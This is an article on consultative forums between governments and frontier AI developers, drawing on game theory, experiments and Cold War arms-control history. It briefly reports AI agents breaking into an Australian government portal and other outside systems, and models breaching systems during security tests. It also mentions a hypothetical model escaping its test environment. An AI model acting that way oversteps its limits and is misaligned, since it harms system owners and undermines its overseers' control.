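# Consultative bodies between governments and frontier AI developers

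## What a consultative body is, and why states and AI developers distrust each other

A consultative body is a standing forum whose members meet repeatedly to exchange information and discuss shared concerns. Its conclusions are not binding. Governments have used such forums mostly with their rivals. American and Soviet officials met in one for years to discuss suspected breaches of their arms-control agreements, and navies, alliances and treaty members have run others. More recently, governments, companies and researchers have set up or proposed similar forums for artificial intelligence, where officials would meet with frontier AI developers. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

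The case for these forums is that regular talk may reduce mistrust, the belief that the other side is likely to exploit one's cooperation, whether or not it would. The case against them is that speakers give up nothing by talking, and listeners cannot directly check what they say. Much may depend on the body's decision power and its agenda, both of which the founders choose. Decision power is the authority to adopt measures that members must follow or to block what a member wants to do. The agenda is the list of subjects the body may or must discuss, and the founders also choose who writes it.

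Several institutions are easy to confuse with a consultative body. A regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. A negotiating conference produces a text that governments will have to follow, and can end once the text is agreed. A standards body writes technical specifications, which companies usually adopt by choice but which lawmakers may later write into law. A summit is a single event, with no later meeting at which participants must answer for what they said. In June 2026, for example, the French government invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as unprecedented. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is closer to a consultative body. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, brought all 193 member states together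 with companies and researchers, and a second will follow in New York in May 2027. Its mandate ends with that second session, so it is not yet clear whether it counts as a standing body.

A state that joins a consultative body keeps all its legal powers, and a company that joins keeps its freedom to refuse. A state can talk with a company while coercing it, as the US Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since September 2025) did with Anthropic in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and the company insisted on two exceptions. On March 3 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of procurement for national security systems. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and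 wrote that they were "very close here", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These were contract negotiations, but a consultative forum would also have left the department's powers unchanged.

### What states fear

Officials cannot easily see what an unreleased model can do. Before Anthropic let anyone outside the company use Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. An official who distrusts the company has to wonder what such a briefing left out, and Michael distrusted Anthropic. In the memo that justified the designation, he described Claude as a black box in the hands of a hostile party, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how such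 a backdoor would work, and the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. This is mistrust in the sense defined above, because the fear had real consequences whether or not it had a basis.

A second fear is that companies will keep accidents to themselves. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on September 24 and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The government said no personal information was exposed. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such episodes. Companies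 also largely decide who may investigate. When OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate a separate break-in by its agents, it set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of an episode that had lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

States also fear that a model or its maker will refuse to help when the state needs it. Anthropic challenged its blacklisting in two courts, under different statutes. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges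 found it reasonable to worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The California judge had ruled the other way a month earlier. Anthropic's request for a rehearing in Washington was still pending on November 20, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

The two courts agreed about Anthropic's motives but applied different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the judge found no sign of a saboteur. The appeals court accepted that finding but held that its own statute requires no ill will. A government can therefore distrust a company's intentions, or it can trust them fully and still doubt that the product will be available when needed. A forum might ease the first doubt, but it would do much less for the second, because Anthropic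 had been open all along about the restrictions it meant to keep.

### What developers fear

The nearest thing to seizure so far has been a threat. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that at a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei he would either blacklist Anthropic or invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company gave way by Friday. The act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. The aim here was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs, without safeguards, so its owners would have kept the company but lost control of what it makes.

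The threat arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic could not have policed either limit, because it does not see the military's prompts and its usage policy is a contractual promise without technical controls to enforce it. Officials, in turn, cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

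Developers worry about leaked secrets even where their relations with officials are good. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, and the institutes have formed an international network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that if the British or American institute shares proprietary information too widely, companies may stop supplying it, at least where no law compels them. She would therefore keep pre-release test results out of the network by default, since they could leak to a company's competitors. But she also thinks openness between institutes could serve as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to show other governments that one's intentions are not hostile.

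Finally, a developer may fear that the state will punish it and spare its competitors. The California judge concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them, and that this was unlawful retaliation. The appeals court rejected the company's free-speech claim in the parallel case, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), so the legal question is unsettled. But an executive who has watched this happen to a rival already has a reason to say less in front of officials, in a forum or elsewhere.

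### Governments that host no frontier developer

Most governments cannot regulate a frontier developer at home or quickly build a substitute. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75%, and China's at about 15%. If a health ministry in a third country runs on an American model, it depends on both the company that sells the model and the US government's permission.

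That permission ended in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026) says in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats had already complained to him that the prerelease review of Mythos at first admitted only American participants. He counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own, and lists distrust of US technology, companies and government among the leading reasons. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, but Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) still called the American approach volatile. A forum limited to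 the US government and American developers does nothing for these other governments, and might look to them like collusion.

### The legal tools that recur

Export controls are a government's power to forbid or license the supply of a product or service to foreigners. In the United States, the main statute for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company by letter that it needs a license for an activity, if the department finds that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have sent these "is-informed" letters to chip exporters fairly regularly, and that only the breadth of the letter to Anthropic was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends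 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the license requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Because the government does not publish these letters, a company could take part in a forum while under an order that no other participant has read.

Prerelease access lets a government or an outside evaluator use a model before the public can. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days of prerelease access, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to Kerry, the companies faced a 90-day period before negotiation cut it to 30. The order does not specify what officials are to evaluate in that time, beyond deciding whether a model belongs in the scheme. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the safety institutes, has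 testing agreements with five developers. It is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

Competition law, or antitrust law, forbids rivals to collude, for instance by fixing prices or jointly holding back supply. It complicates safety work because an agreement to delay a risky product can resemble an agreement to restrict output. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that even exchanging technical safety information may breach competition law, and concludes that a government or private governance body must act as an intermediary between companies. Companies therefore have a reason, unrelated to trust, to want officials involved.

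The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups that advise the US government and include outsiders. Congress passed it because some committees seemed duplicative, inefficient and poorly supervised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Each committee needs a charter that defines its mission, and a federal officer calls its meetings and approves the agenda. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a set of slides from the General Services Administration, lists the rules for meetings: 15 days' public notice, public access, minutes, and the right of any member of the public to submit a written statement. The agency can close a session on classified or proprietary matters, but only if its lawyers and its head approve in advance.

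These rules both help and hinder a forum on frontier AI. Open meetings address the suspicion that companies are writing policy in private, but they also discourage executives from admitting near misses. The two weeks' notice is awkward for a body that wants to meet in the week of an accident. Federal regulations, published in the eCFR, generally exempt a subcommittee from the Act's requirements if it reports only to its parent committee. Members can therefore speak more frankly there, but outsiders see only the conclusions and not the discussion behind them.

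### Four questions to ask of any forum

Forums on nuclear treaties, naval accidents and AI models seem to have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. Who sits in it? The members may be states only, one state and its companies, or a wider mix, and the people they send may or may not have the authority to speak for them.
2. What may the body do? It may only discuss, or it may also inspect, recommend or decide. Where it decides by consensus, so that it adopts nothing if any member objects, each member holds a veto.
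3. Who sets the agenda? In the consultations before the UN's Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Whoever settles a disagreement like that determines what the forum is for.
4. What happened to it in a crisis? Members may have used it, ignored it, suspended it or walked out.

### What would count as less mistrust

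Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the evidence has to come from what members do. They might use the forum to settle a dispute they would otherwise have taken to court or the newspapers. Familiar kinds of incidents might become rarer. Companies or states might disclose information that no law requires them to, and they might keep meeting during a crisis, when walking out would be easy.

All of these can mislead. A dispute may end because one side gave up, and members can keep meeting out of habit when they have nothing left to tell each other. Disclosure needs particular care. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Anthropic published its account on July 30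 and Meta followed on August 5. Google confirmed its part on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked. A count of disclosures would score Anthropic and Google the same, though Google's is better evidence of press pressure than of trust.

Relations may improve after a forum is founded without the forum having caused the improvement. Governments often found one when relations are already getting better, because two sides that agree on nothing are unlikely to agree to meet regularly. The improving relations then lead to both the forum and the good behavior that its supporters credit to it. Governments found other forums after a frightening accident, when relations are near their lowest and likely to recover somewhat anyway. A forum's successes are also hard to count, because an accident that the talks prevented leaves no record.

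Efforts to earn trust can also take a long time to work. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. The Obama administration responded by declassifying a large amount of material and adding safeguards for foreigners, and the companies involved began to publish how many requests for data they received. Europeans remained distrustful despite these measures, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two transatlantic data agreements. Someone judging the measures after two years would have called them a failure, but that may have been too early to judge.

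A change within an existing forum gives better evidence of the forum's effect on its members than its founding does. If the agenda or powers change while the members stay the same, there are fewer other explanations for what the members do next. Crises also help rule out other explanations, because if members keep sharing information while relations are getting worse, a general improvement in relations cannot be the reason.

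## How talk without decisions can build trust, and how decision power changes it

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems. The company can tell the government or keep quiet, and the government can work with it on a fix or use its legal powers against it. Both do best if the company reports the problem and the government holds back. But a company that reports the problem and is punished for it does very badly, and so does a government that holds back while the company hides something. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

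In this game, "cooperating" means openness by the company and restraint by the government, and anything else is "defecting". The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Let p be a player's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating then earns 4p on average, and defecting earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two thirds. A player whose estimate is 60% expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. Two such players will both defect and get 2 each, although each would have preferred to cooperate if the other did.

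A forum could help by raising each side's estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate, or by making misplaced trust less harmful. If the payoff from cooperating alone were 1 instead of 0, the estimate needed to justify cooperating would fall from two thirds to one half. Confidentiality rules, or a promise not to prosecute a company over information it volunteers, would reduce the harm of misplaced trust, while talk alone can only raise the estimate.

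### When a promise is worth believing

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk cannot build this trust. A player who plans to defect earns 3 if the other player cooperates and only 2 if not, so it will make the same promise to cooperate as an honest player. A listener who thought cooperation was 60% likely before the promise should therefore still think so afterwards. Economists call such free, unverifiable statements cheap talk.

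Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the strength of this argument but doubted its conclusion. A player who expects the other to believe its promise does best by keeping it, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. Belief in the promise can therefore sustain itself, and so can disbelief. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, calls both views internally consistent, so the question has to be settled by evidence about how people behave.

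The harder case is a partner who would rather exploit trust than return it. If that partner gets 5 instead of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, it will defect whatever it expects the other side to do. Reassuring it is then pointless, and the other side needs to tell it apart from a trustworthy partner. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) addresses this problem with costly signals, which are acts that a trustworthy party would take but an untrustworthy one would avoid because it would lose too much by them. In Kydd's model, two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

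The deeper the mistrust, the more a party has to sacrifice to earn trust. Suppose a government thinks that half of all developers are trustworthy, and that all of the trustworthy ones and half of the others would give government testers early access to a model. Among 100 developers, 75 would give access, and 50 of those would be trustworthy, so the government can now put the chance that a developer giving access is trustworthy at two thirds. If the government starts out believing that only 20 in 100 are trustworthy, the chance reaches two thirds only if no more than one in eight of the others would give access. Deeply distrusted parties therefore need to make the largest sacrifices when doing so is also riskiest.

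In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, and the signals changed players' behavior in the direction he predicted. Talk is still useful alongside such signals, because officials can say in a forum which step would persuade them, and a company can explain a step that officials might otherwise misread.

### What talk does in the laboratory

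Charness tested Aumann's objection in Barcelona on 252 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds of a stag hunt in pairs of strangers, reshuffled between rounds, and earned about $10. In each round, one of the two marked a slip of paper to say which move they intended to make, and then both chose. One version of the game had the two-thirds threshold worked out above, and another raised it to seven eighths.

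Aumann's conclusion did not describe how people behaved in this test. Without messages, pairs reached the best outcome 16% of the time, and cooperation declined over the rounds. With messages, they reached it 86% of the time, and the higher threshold made almost no difference. Senders kept 94% of their promises to cooperate.

But Charness also found conditions under which talk stopped working. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does, 79% of senders promised to cooperate and about one in ten of those did. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairings. In another version of the stag hunt, with the same payoffs as before, senders had to choose their move before writing the message. The share of pairings that reached the best outcome fell to 38%. Two of the six groups cooperated almost always and two hardly ever. If this carries over, a company will find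 it easier to win trust by talking about a model it has not yet decided to release than by giving assurances about one already on sale.

In a forum, unlike in the Barcelona experiment, both sides talk. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. They announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even after both had promised, players cooperated in only half of cases. In a second game, where a defector earned the same whatever the other player did and so had nothing to gain from lying, they cooperated in 96% of such cases. Aumann would expect roughly that gap. But when Charness ran the first game with one-way messages, 84% of pairs reached the best outcome, so two-way promises may just be harder to read. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments, Agranov also finds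 that two-way messages are less reliable than one-way ones in stag hunts. She adds that messages help much less when only one player stands to gain from the better outcome.

Researchers have more evidence from social dilemmas, games with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma but often more players. Standard theory predicts that talk will not change how people play them. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of published experiments for factors that consistently changed people's choices, and found that the theory of pure self-interest was least accurate about the role of language. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for the social sciences. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written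 messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) put the average increase in cooperation in the two reviews at 40 percentage points.

For comparison, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, found an effect of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The experiments on communication and incentives differ, so these figures don't show that talking works better than fining, but the effect of talking is at least in the same range as that of incentives that change the payoffs. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a much larger review, likewise found that sanctions and communication raise cooperation most.

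The effect of talk depends heavily on its form. Agranov reports that players who may only announce their intended move in a social dilemma gain little or nothing over players who stay silent. Free conversation works much better. In one trust game, players who wrote their own messages won over some partners, while a ready-made promise from the experimenters had no effect. A forum where delegates read prepared statements may resemble the ready-made promise more than free conversation.

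An experiment by He and colleagues tested why conversation increases cooperation. Pairs of Dutch subjects played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma under four conditions. When partners met only after choosing, 21% cooperated, and a silent ten-second meeting beforehand raised this only slightly. Two minutes of talk beforehand raised cooperation to 43% when promises were banned and to 77% when talk was unrestricted. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the total gain to subjects working out whether their partner was cooperative, and the rest to reluctance to break a promise.

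This finding is less encouraging for a forum than it sounds. A student who judges her partner's face and manner is judging the person who will make the choice, whereas an official who meets a company's head of policy is judging an employee who may be sincere but may not know what the chief executive will decide next month. This is a reason to send people who can commit their organizations, or who at least take part in the decision.

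A forum that meets regularly has an advantage over these one-shot games. Ostrom (2009), in *Analyzing Collective Action*, notes that people who meet repeatedly use the talk to criticize, often in a moralizing tone, those who broke earlier promises. Agranov describes a similar pattern among experimental price-setting firms, whose collusion needed repeated conversation. Prices tended to fall in rounds when the experimenters forbade it. The result supports standing forums over single summits. It also explains why competition authorities worry when rivals meet regularly, even if they sign nothing.

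The arithmetic of the stag hunt applies to anyone with those payoffs, but states and companies differ from the students in these experiments. Charness himself points out that reputation, which his anonymous design removed, may make real promises more reliable. Other differences work against the forum, because delegates speak on instructions, the stakes are enormous, and the parties are far from equal. Agranov cites one experiment in which face-to-face talk raised contributions when group members differed in either wealth or what they gained from the common project, but not when they differed in both, as a government and a developer do. A 2003 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Tim Wildschut also found that groups playing against groups compete harder than individuals do. The experiments are good evidence that cheap talk can change behavior when standard theory says it should not, but the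 40-percentage-point figure should not be treated as a forecast for talks between governments and developers.

### How much an interested party can credibly report

The players so far have talked mostly about their intentions, but companies in a forum on AI would often talk about what they know, such as how a model behaved in testing. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much an informed party can credibly tell a decision-maker whose interests differ from its own.

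Suppose a model's safety is a number s, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, that only the developer knows. The government chooses how permissive to be and wants permissiveness to equal s. The developer wants it to equal s + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the permissiveness chosen and the permissiveness it wanted. Before the government chooses, the developer sends it a report, which nobody can check and which doesn't itself affect either side's loss.

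Exact reports would not stay honest for long. If the government believed every figure, a developer with s = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. The developer can still have reason to be honest if its reports are vaguer. Suppose, still with b = 0.1, that it says only "low" (below 0.3) or "high", and the government responds with the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. The response is 0.15 too low if it tells the truth and 0.35 too high if it lies, so it tells the truth. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the reports. The dividing line therefore has to be at 0.3.

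The same condition must hold at every dividing line, so each range is 4b wider than the one below it. N reports therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The last column of the table gives the government's average squared error when the reports are as fine as possible.

| Conflict of interest (b) | Most distinct reports | Dividing lines | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
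| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1, which says nothing | none | 0.083 |

When b = 0.25, the government learns nothing from the developer's reports. The other rows show the most it could learn, because officials may ignore every report, and a developer that expects this has no reason to report carefully.

In this model, an official learns more when a developer admits to a serious problem than when it says all is well. With b = 0.05, the lowest report places safety within a range 0.13 wide, while the highest leaves a range of 0.53. The government's uncertainty also hurts the developer. The developer's average loss is the government's plus b squared, so more accurate reports benefit both equally, and the developer would be better off if it could commit to honesty in advance.

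People communicate somewhat better than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested a version of it in the laboratory and reported in 2006 that senders told the truth more often, and receivers believed them more, than the model predicts. But less information got through as the conflict of interest grew, which is consistent with the model. Agranov describes a related game in which players exaggerated their private information, but talking still helped them coordinate.

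### When a decision raises the stakes of candor

The size of b depends on how the government will use the report as well as on the company's character. A company has little reason to distort its description of a flaw if officials will use it only to warn other developers, but much more reason if the description will determine whether the company may sell its model. Giving a forum the power to approve or block releases can therefore make its members less informative. In the table, raising b from 0.05 to 0.1 nearly doubles the government's error.

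The argument that decision power makes developers less candid assumes that little would follow from the talk without it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the government always makes a decision, and the developer doesn't care whether it does so in the meeting or elsewhere. American developers have seen the state blacklist one of them, and they already have reason to be guarded in a forum without powers, since an official can pass on what they say to a department that has them. Giving the forum decision power may therefore make them only slightly less candid.

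A credible limit on how the state may use what it hears would lower b. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that threats work only when the target also believes that compliance will bring restraint. Similarly, a company that expects punishment whether or not it confesses has no reason to confess. A forum with narrow, predictable decision powers might therefore draw out more information than a consultative one, but only if those powers replaced wider ones that officials use at will, rather than adding to them.

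A government usually has no authority over another country's developers, so giving an international forum the power to make decisions may create stakes that were not there before. NATO and Russia tried this when they moved from a consultative council to one that could make decisions.

Letting officials verify developers' evidence changes the problem more than any voting rule does. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed what happens when a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Applied to AI, their argument is that the developers with the safest models show their test results. Officials then assume that those who stay silent are below average, so the best of the silent ones show theirs too, and this continues until officials treat silence as a sign of bad results. The argument holds only if officials know that the evidence exists and can verify it. Officials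 could partly meet these conditions through prerelease access to models, but not through conversation.

The economist Wouter Dessein concluded in 2002 that keeping a decision can do more harm than giving it to a mildly biased expert. In the example above, if the government let the developer choose, its squared error would be b squared, or 0.01 when b is 0.1. If it listened to the developer's reports and then decided for itself, its squared error would average 0.031. Few governments would hand over decisions about dangerous models on this basis, since the result depends on b being small and on the government knowing that it is. But it does show that leaving a decision with the less informed party has a disadvantage, which people tend to overlook when they call for stronger powers.

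### Voting rules and audiences

International forums that can make decisions usually do so by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Members like the veto because it protects them, but it may make their discussion less honest. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen argued this in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). In their model, committee members with private evidence and private leanings talk, then vote on whether to leave the status quo. If full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is possible under any other voting rule, but the reverse does not hold. Unanimity supports full honesty only if everyone knows that all members want the same thing.

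Roughly, the reason is that a member's words matter only when they change the result. Under unanimity, a member who favors the measure can make a difference only by winning over a holdout, so he is always tempted to overstate the case. Under majority rule he is more honest, because he cannot tell whether a skeptic or an enthusiast holds the deciding vote. If it is an enthusiast, the member's exaggeration may push through a measure that the member himself would have rejected on the full evidence.

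Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested such committees in a laboratory, letting members send any message to anyone under majority, supermajority and unanimity rules. According to Agranov's account of their 2011 paper, free conversation made decisions considerably better and shrank the differences between the rules, especially when members had the same preferences. In an earlier experiment that replaced conversation with a straw poll, people revealed less than theory predicted and the poll did little to improve the result. So the choice of voting rule may matter less than the theory suggests if members can talk freely and want roughly the same thing. It is not clear that governments and developers do want roughly the same thing.

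When members' interests clash, the voting rule matters a good deal, but here the effect favors giving each member a veto. Agranov and Tergiman had groups divide a sum of money. Under majority rule, members used private messages to undercut one another for a place in the winning coalition, and the proposer took a larger share than when members could not talk. Under unanimity, most of the talk was public and about fairness, and the shares became more equal. A consensus rule could thus make members less candid about facts but more considerate in dividing benefits. Which matters more depends on the forum's agenda, and a forum set up to learn why a model escaped its test environment needs candor about facts.

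Members also adjust what they say to whoever will read it. Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had long taped its meetings to prepare the minutes, but most members believed that the recordings did not survive. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve went on to publish them after a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared the debates before and after, and found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposals once they knew that outsiders would read their words. Publicity is the most likely explanation, because the membership and the task had changed little.

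In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analyzed the same transcripts by computer and found that less experienced members conformed more after 1993 but also came better prepared, with more data and a wider range of topics. They judged the second effect stronger. An AI forum under the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act might therefore get well-researched presentations and little open disagreement. Delaying publication does not seem to be enough to keep participants candid, since committee members held back despite a five-year delay. An executive describing a near miss, unlike a committee member discussing forecasts, would also be thinking about lawsuits.

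### What talk has done among states

The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen argues in *Power in Concert* (2013) that publicity among the members themselves can restrain them. In her account, states that declare a shared aim to one another face to face find it harder to act alone afterwards, because they have to justify themselves in terms the others accept. Her main case is the Concert of Europe, the consultation that the great powers began after defeating Napoleon. When Greeks rose against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Russia had religious and strategic reasons to intervene, but Tsar Alexander I at first held back while Britain and Austria appealed to his commitments to the alliance.

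Mitzen's argument could explain Tsar Alexander's restraint, but so could his fear of revolution everywhere or the risk that a war would unite the other powers against him. The Concert also failed to keep the powers from fighting one another in the Crimea in the 1850s. Mitzen's mechanism is most plausible where members care about their standing with one another. It may restrain a government that wants to keep a company's trust, but probably not one that regards the company as an enemy, as some American officials regarded Anthropic.

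In *Crafting Cooperation* (2007), Amitav Acharya and Alastair Iain Johnston compare regional institutions in Asia, Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Middle East, and conclude that more formal institutions do not necessarily produce more effective cooperation. The Arab League had a charter and a permanent secretariat but achieved little. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) relied for decades on informal consultation and consensus, and its members avoided major wars with one another.

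This does not show that informality works. Governments consider what they are willing to do when they choose a body's design. In the chapter on the Arab League, Michael Barnett and Etel Solingen argue that Arab leaders wanted a weak body because real unity threatened their own rule. The regional cases are also too few to separate the effect of rules from the effects of other differences between regions. They support only the modest conclusion that formal powers cannot make up for members' unwillingness to use them.

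The ASEAN Regional Forum shows both the use and the limits of a purely consultative body. ASEAN founded it in 1994 to discuss security in Asia and the Pacific. It now has 27 participants, including the United States, China, Russia and North Korea. ASEAN chairs it and the participants proceed by consensus, so great powers that would not accept one another's leadership can attend. A 1995 concept paper set out three stages, from confidence-building measures to preventive diplomacy and then to mechanisms for resolving conflicts. China objected to the last stage, and the participants softened it to the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts".

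The first stage had some effect. Chinese officials arrived suspicious that other countries would use the forum to gang up on China. Johnston's *Social States* (2008) traces how the officials who worked with the forum came to argue within their own government for multilateral security talks. In 1997 China and the Philippines jointly hosted a meeting on confidence-building, although they were in dispute over a reef in the South China Sea. Counting meetings would miss this kind of evidence, but China's wish to calm its neighbors during its economic rise would also explain much of it.

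The second stage, preventive diplomacy, has hardly begun. It would give the forum a role in actual disputes, and members that were content to exchange views have resisted that for three decades. They have found it easier to cooperate on disaster relief. When US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and others raised the South China Sea at the forum's 2010 meeting in Hanoi, China's foreign minister treated it as an attack on his country. The forum continued to meet after China began building artificial islands in the disputed waters a few years later.

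## The Soviet-American Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss their disputes, whereas the ASEAN Regional Forum has mostly kept its members' disputes off the agenda. The two countries also agreed that year to regular talks between their navies, but the commission dealt with nuclear weapons, where each side had much more to fear from a hidden breach.

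The Commission's main subject was the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), which the two governments signed in May 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming warheads. If one country could protect all its territory with them, the other could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and would probably build more missiles. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each.

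The treaty also blocked two indirect ways of building a nationwide defense. Neither side could give anti-aircraft missiles or their radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help aim interceptors. The treaty provided for no inspections. Each government relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them.

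Under Article XIII, the commission would consider questions about compliance and situations that either side found ambiguous. The two sides could also use it to volunteer information and discuss amendments, but it could not rule on complaints. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (December 1972) created the commission, gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and staff, and required at least two sessions a year, normally in Geneva. Either commissioner could call an extra session. Regulations that the commission adopted in 1973 let either commissioner raise any matter within its competence, so neither could keep an awkward subject off the agenda. The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

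Besides consulting, the commission could work out procedures for dismantling weapons, and these became binding once both governments had signed them. But because it had only two members, it could adopt nothing without the consent of both.

The commissioners' discretion was also limited. In Washington, an interagency group reviewed the intelligence and the president decided which questions to raise. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who served as the first American commissioner, concluded from the Soviet replies that his questions were reaching the top leadership in Moscow. He and his successor, Robert Buchheim, described the work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had produced the two agreements the commission oversaw, the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers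 for offensive missiles.

### Two complaints and what came of them

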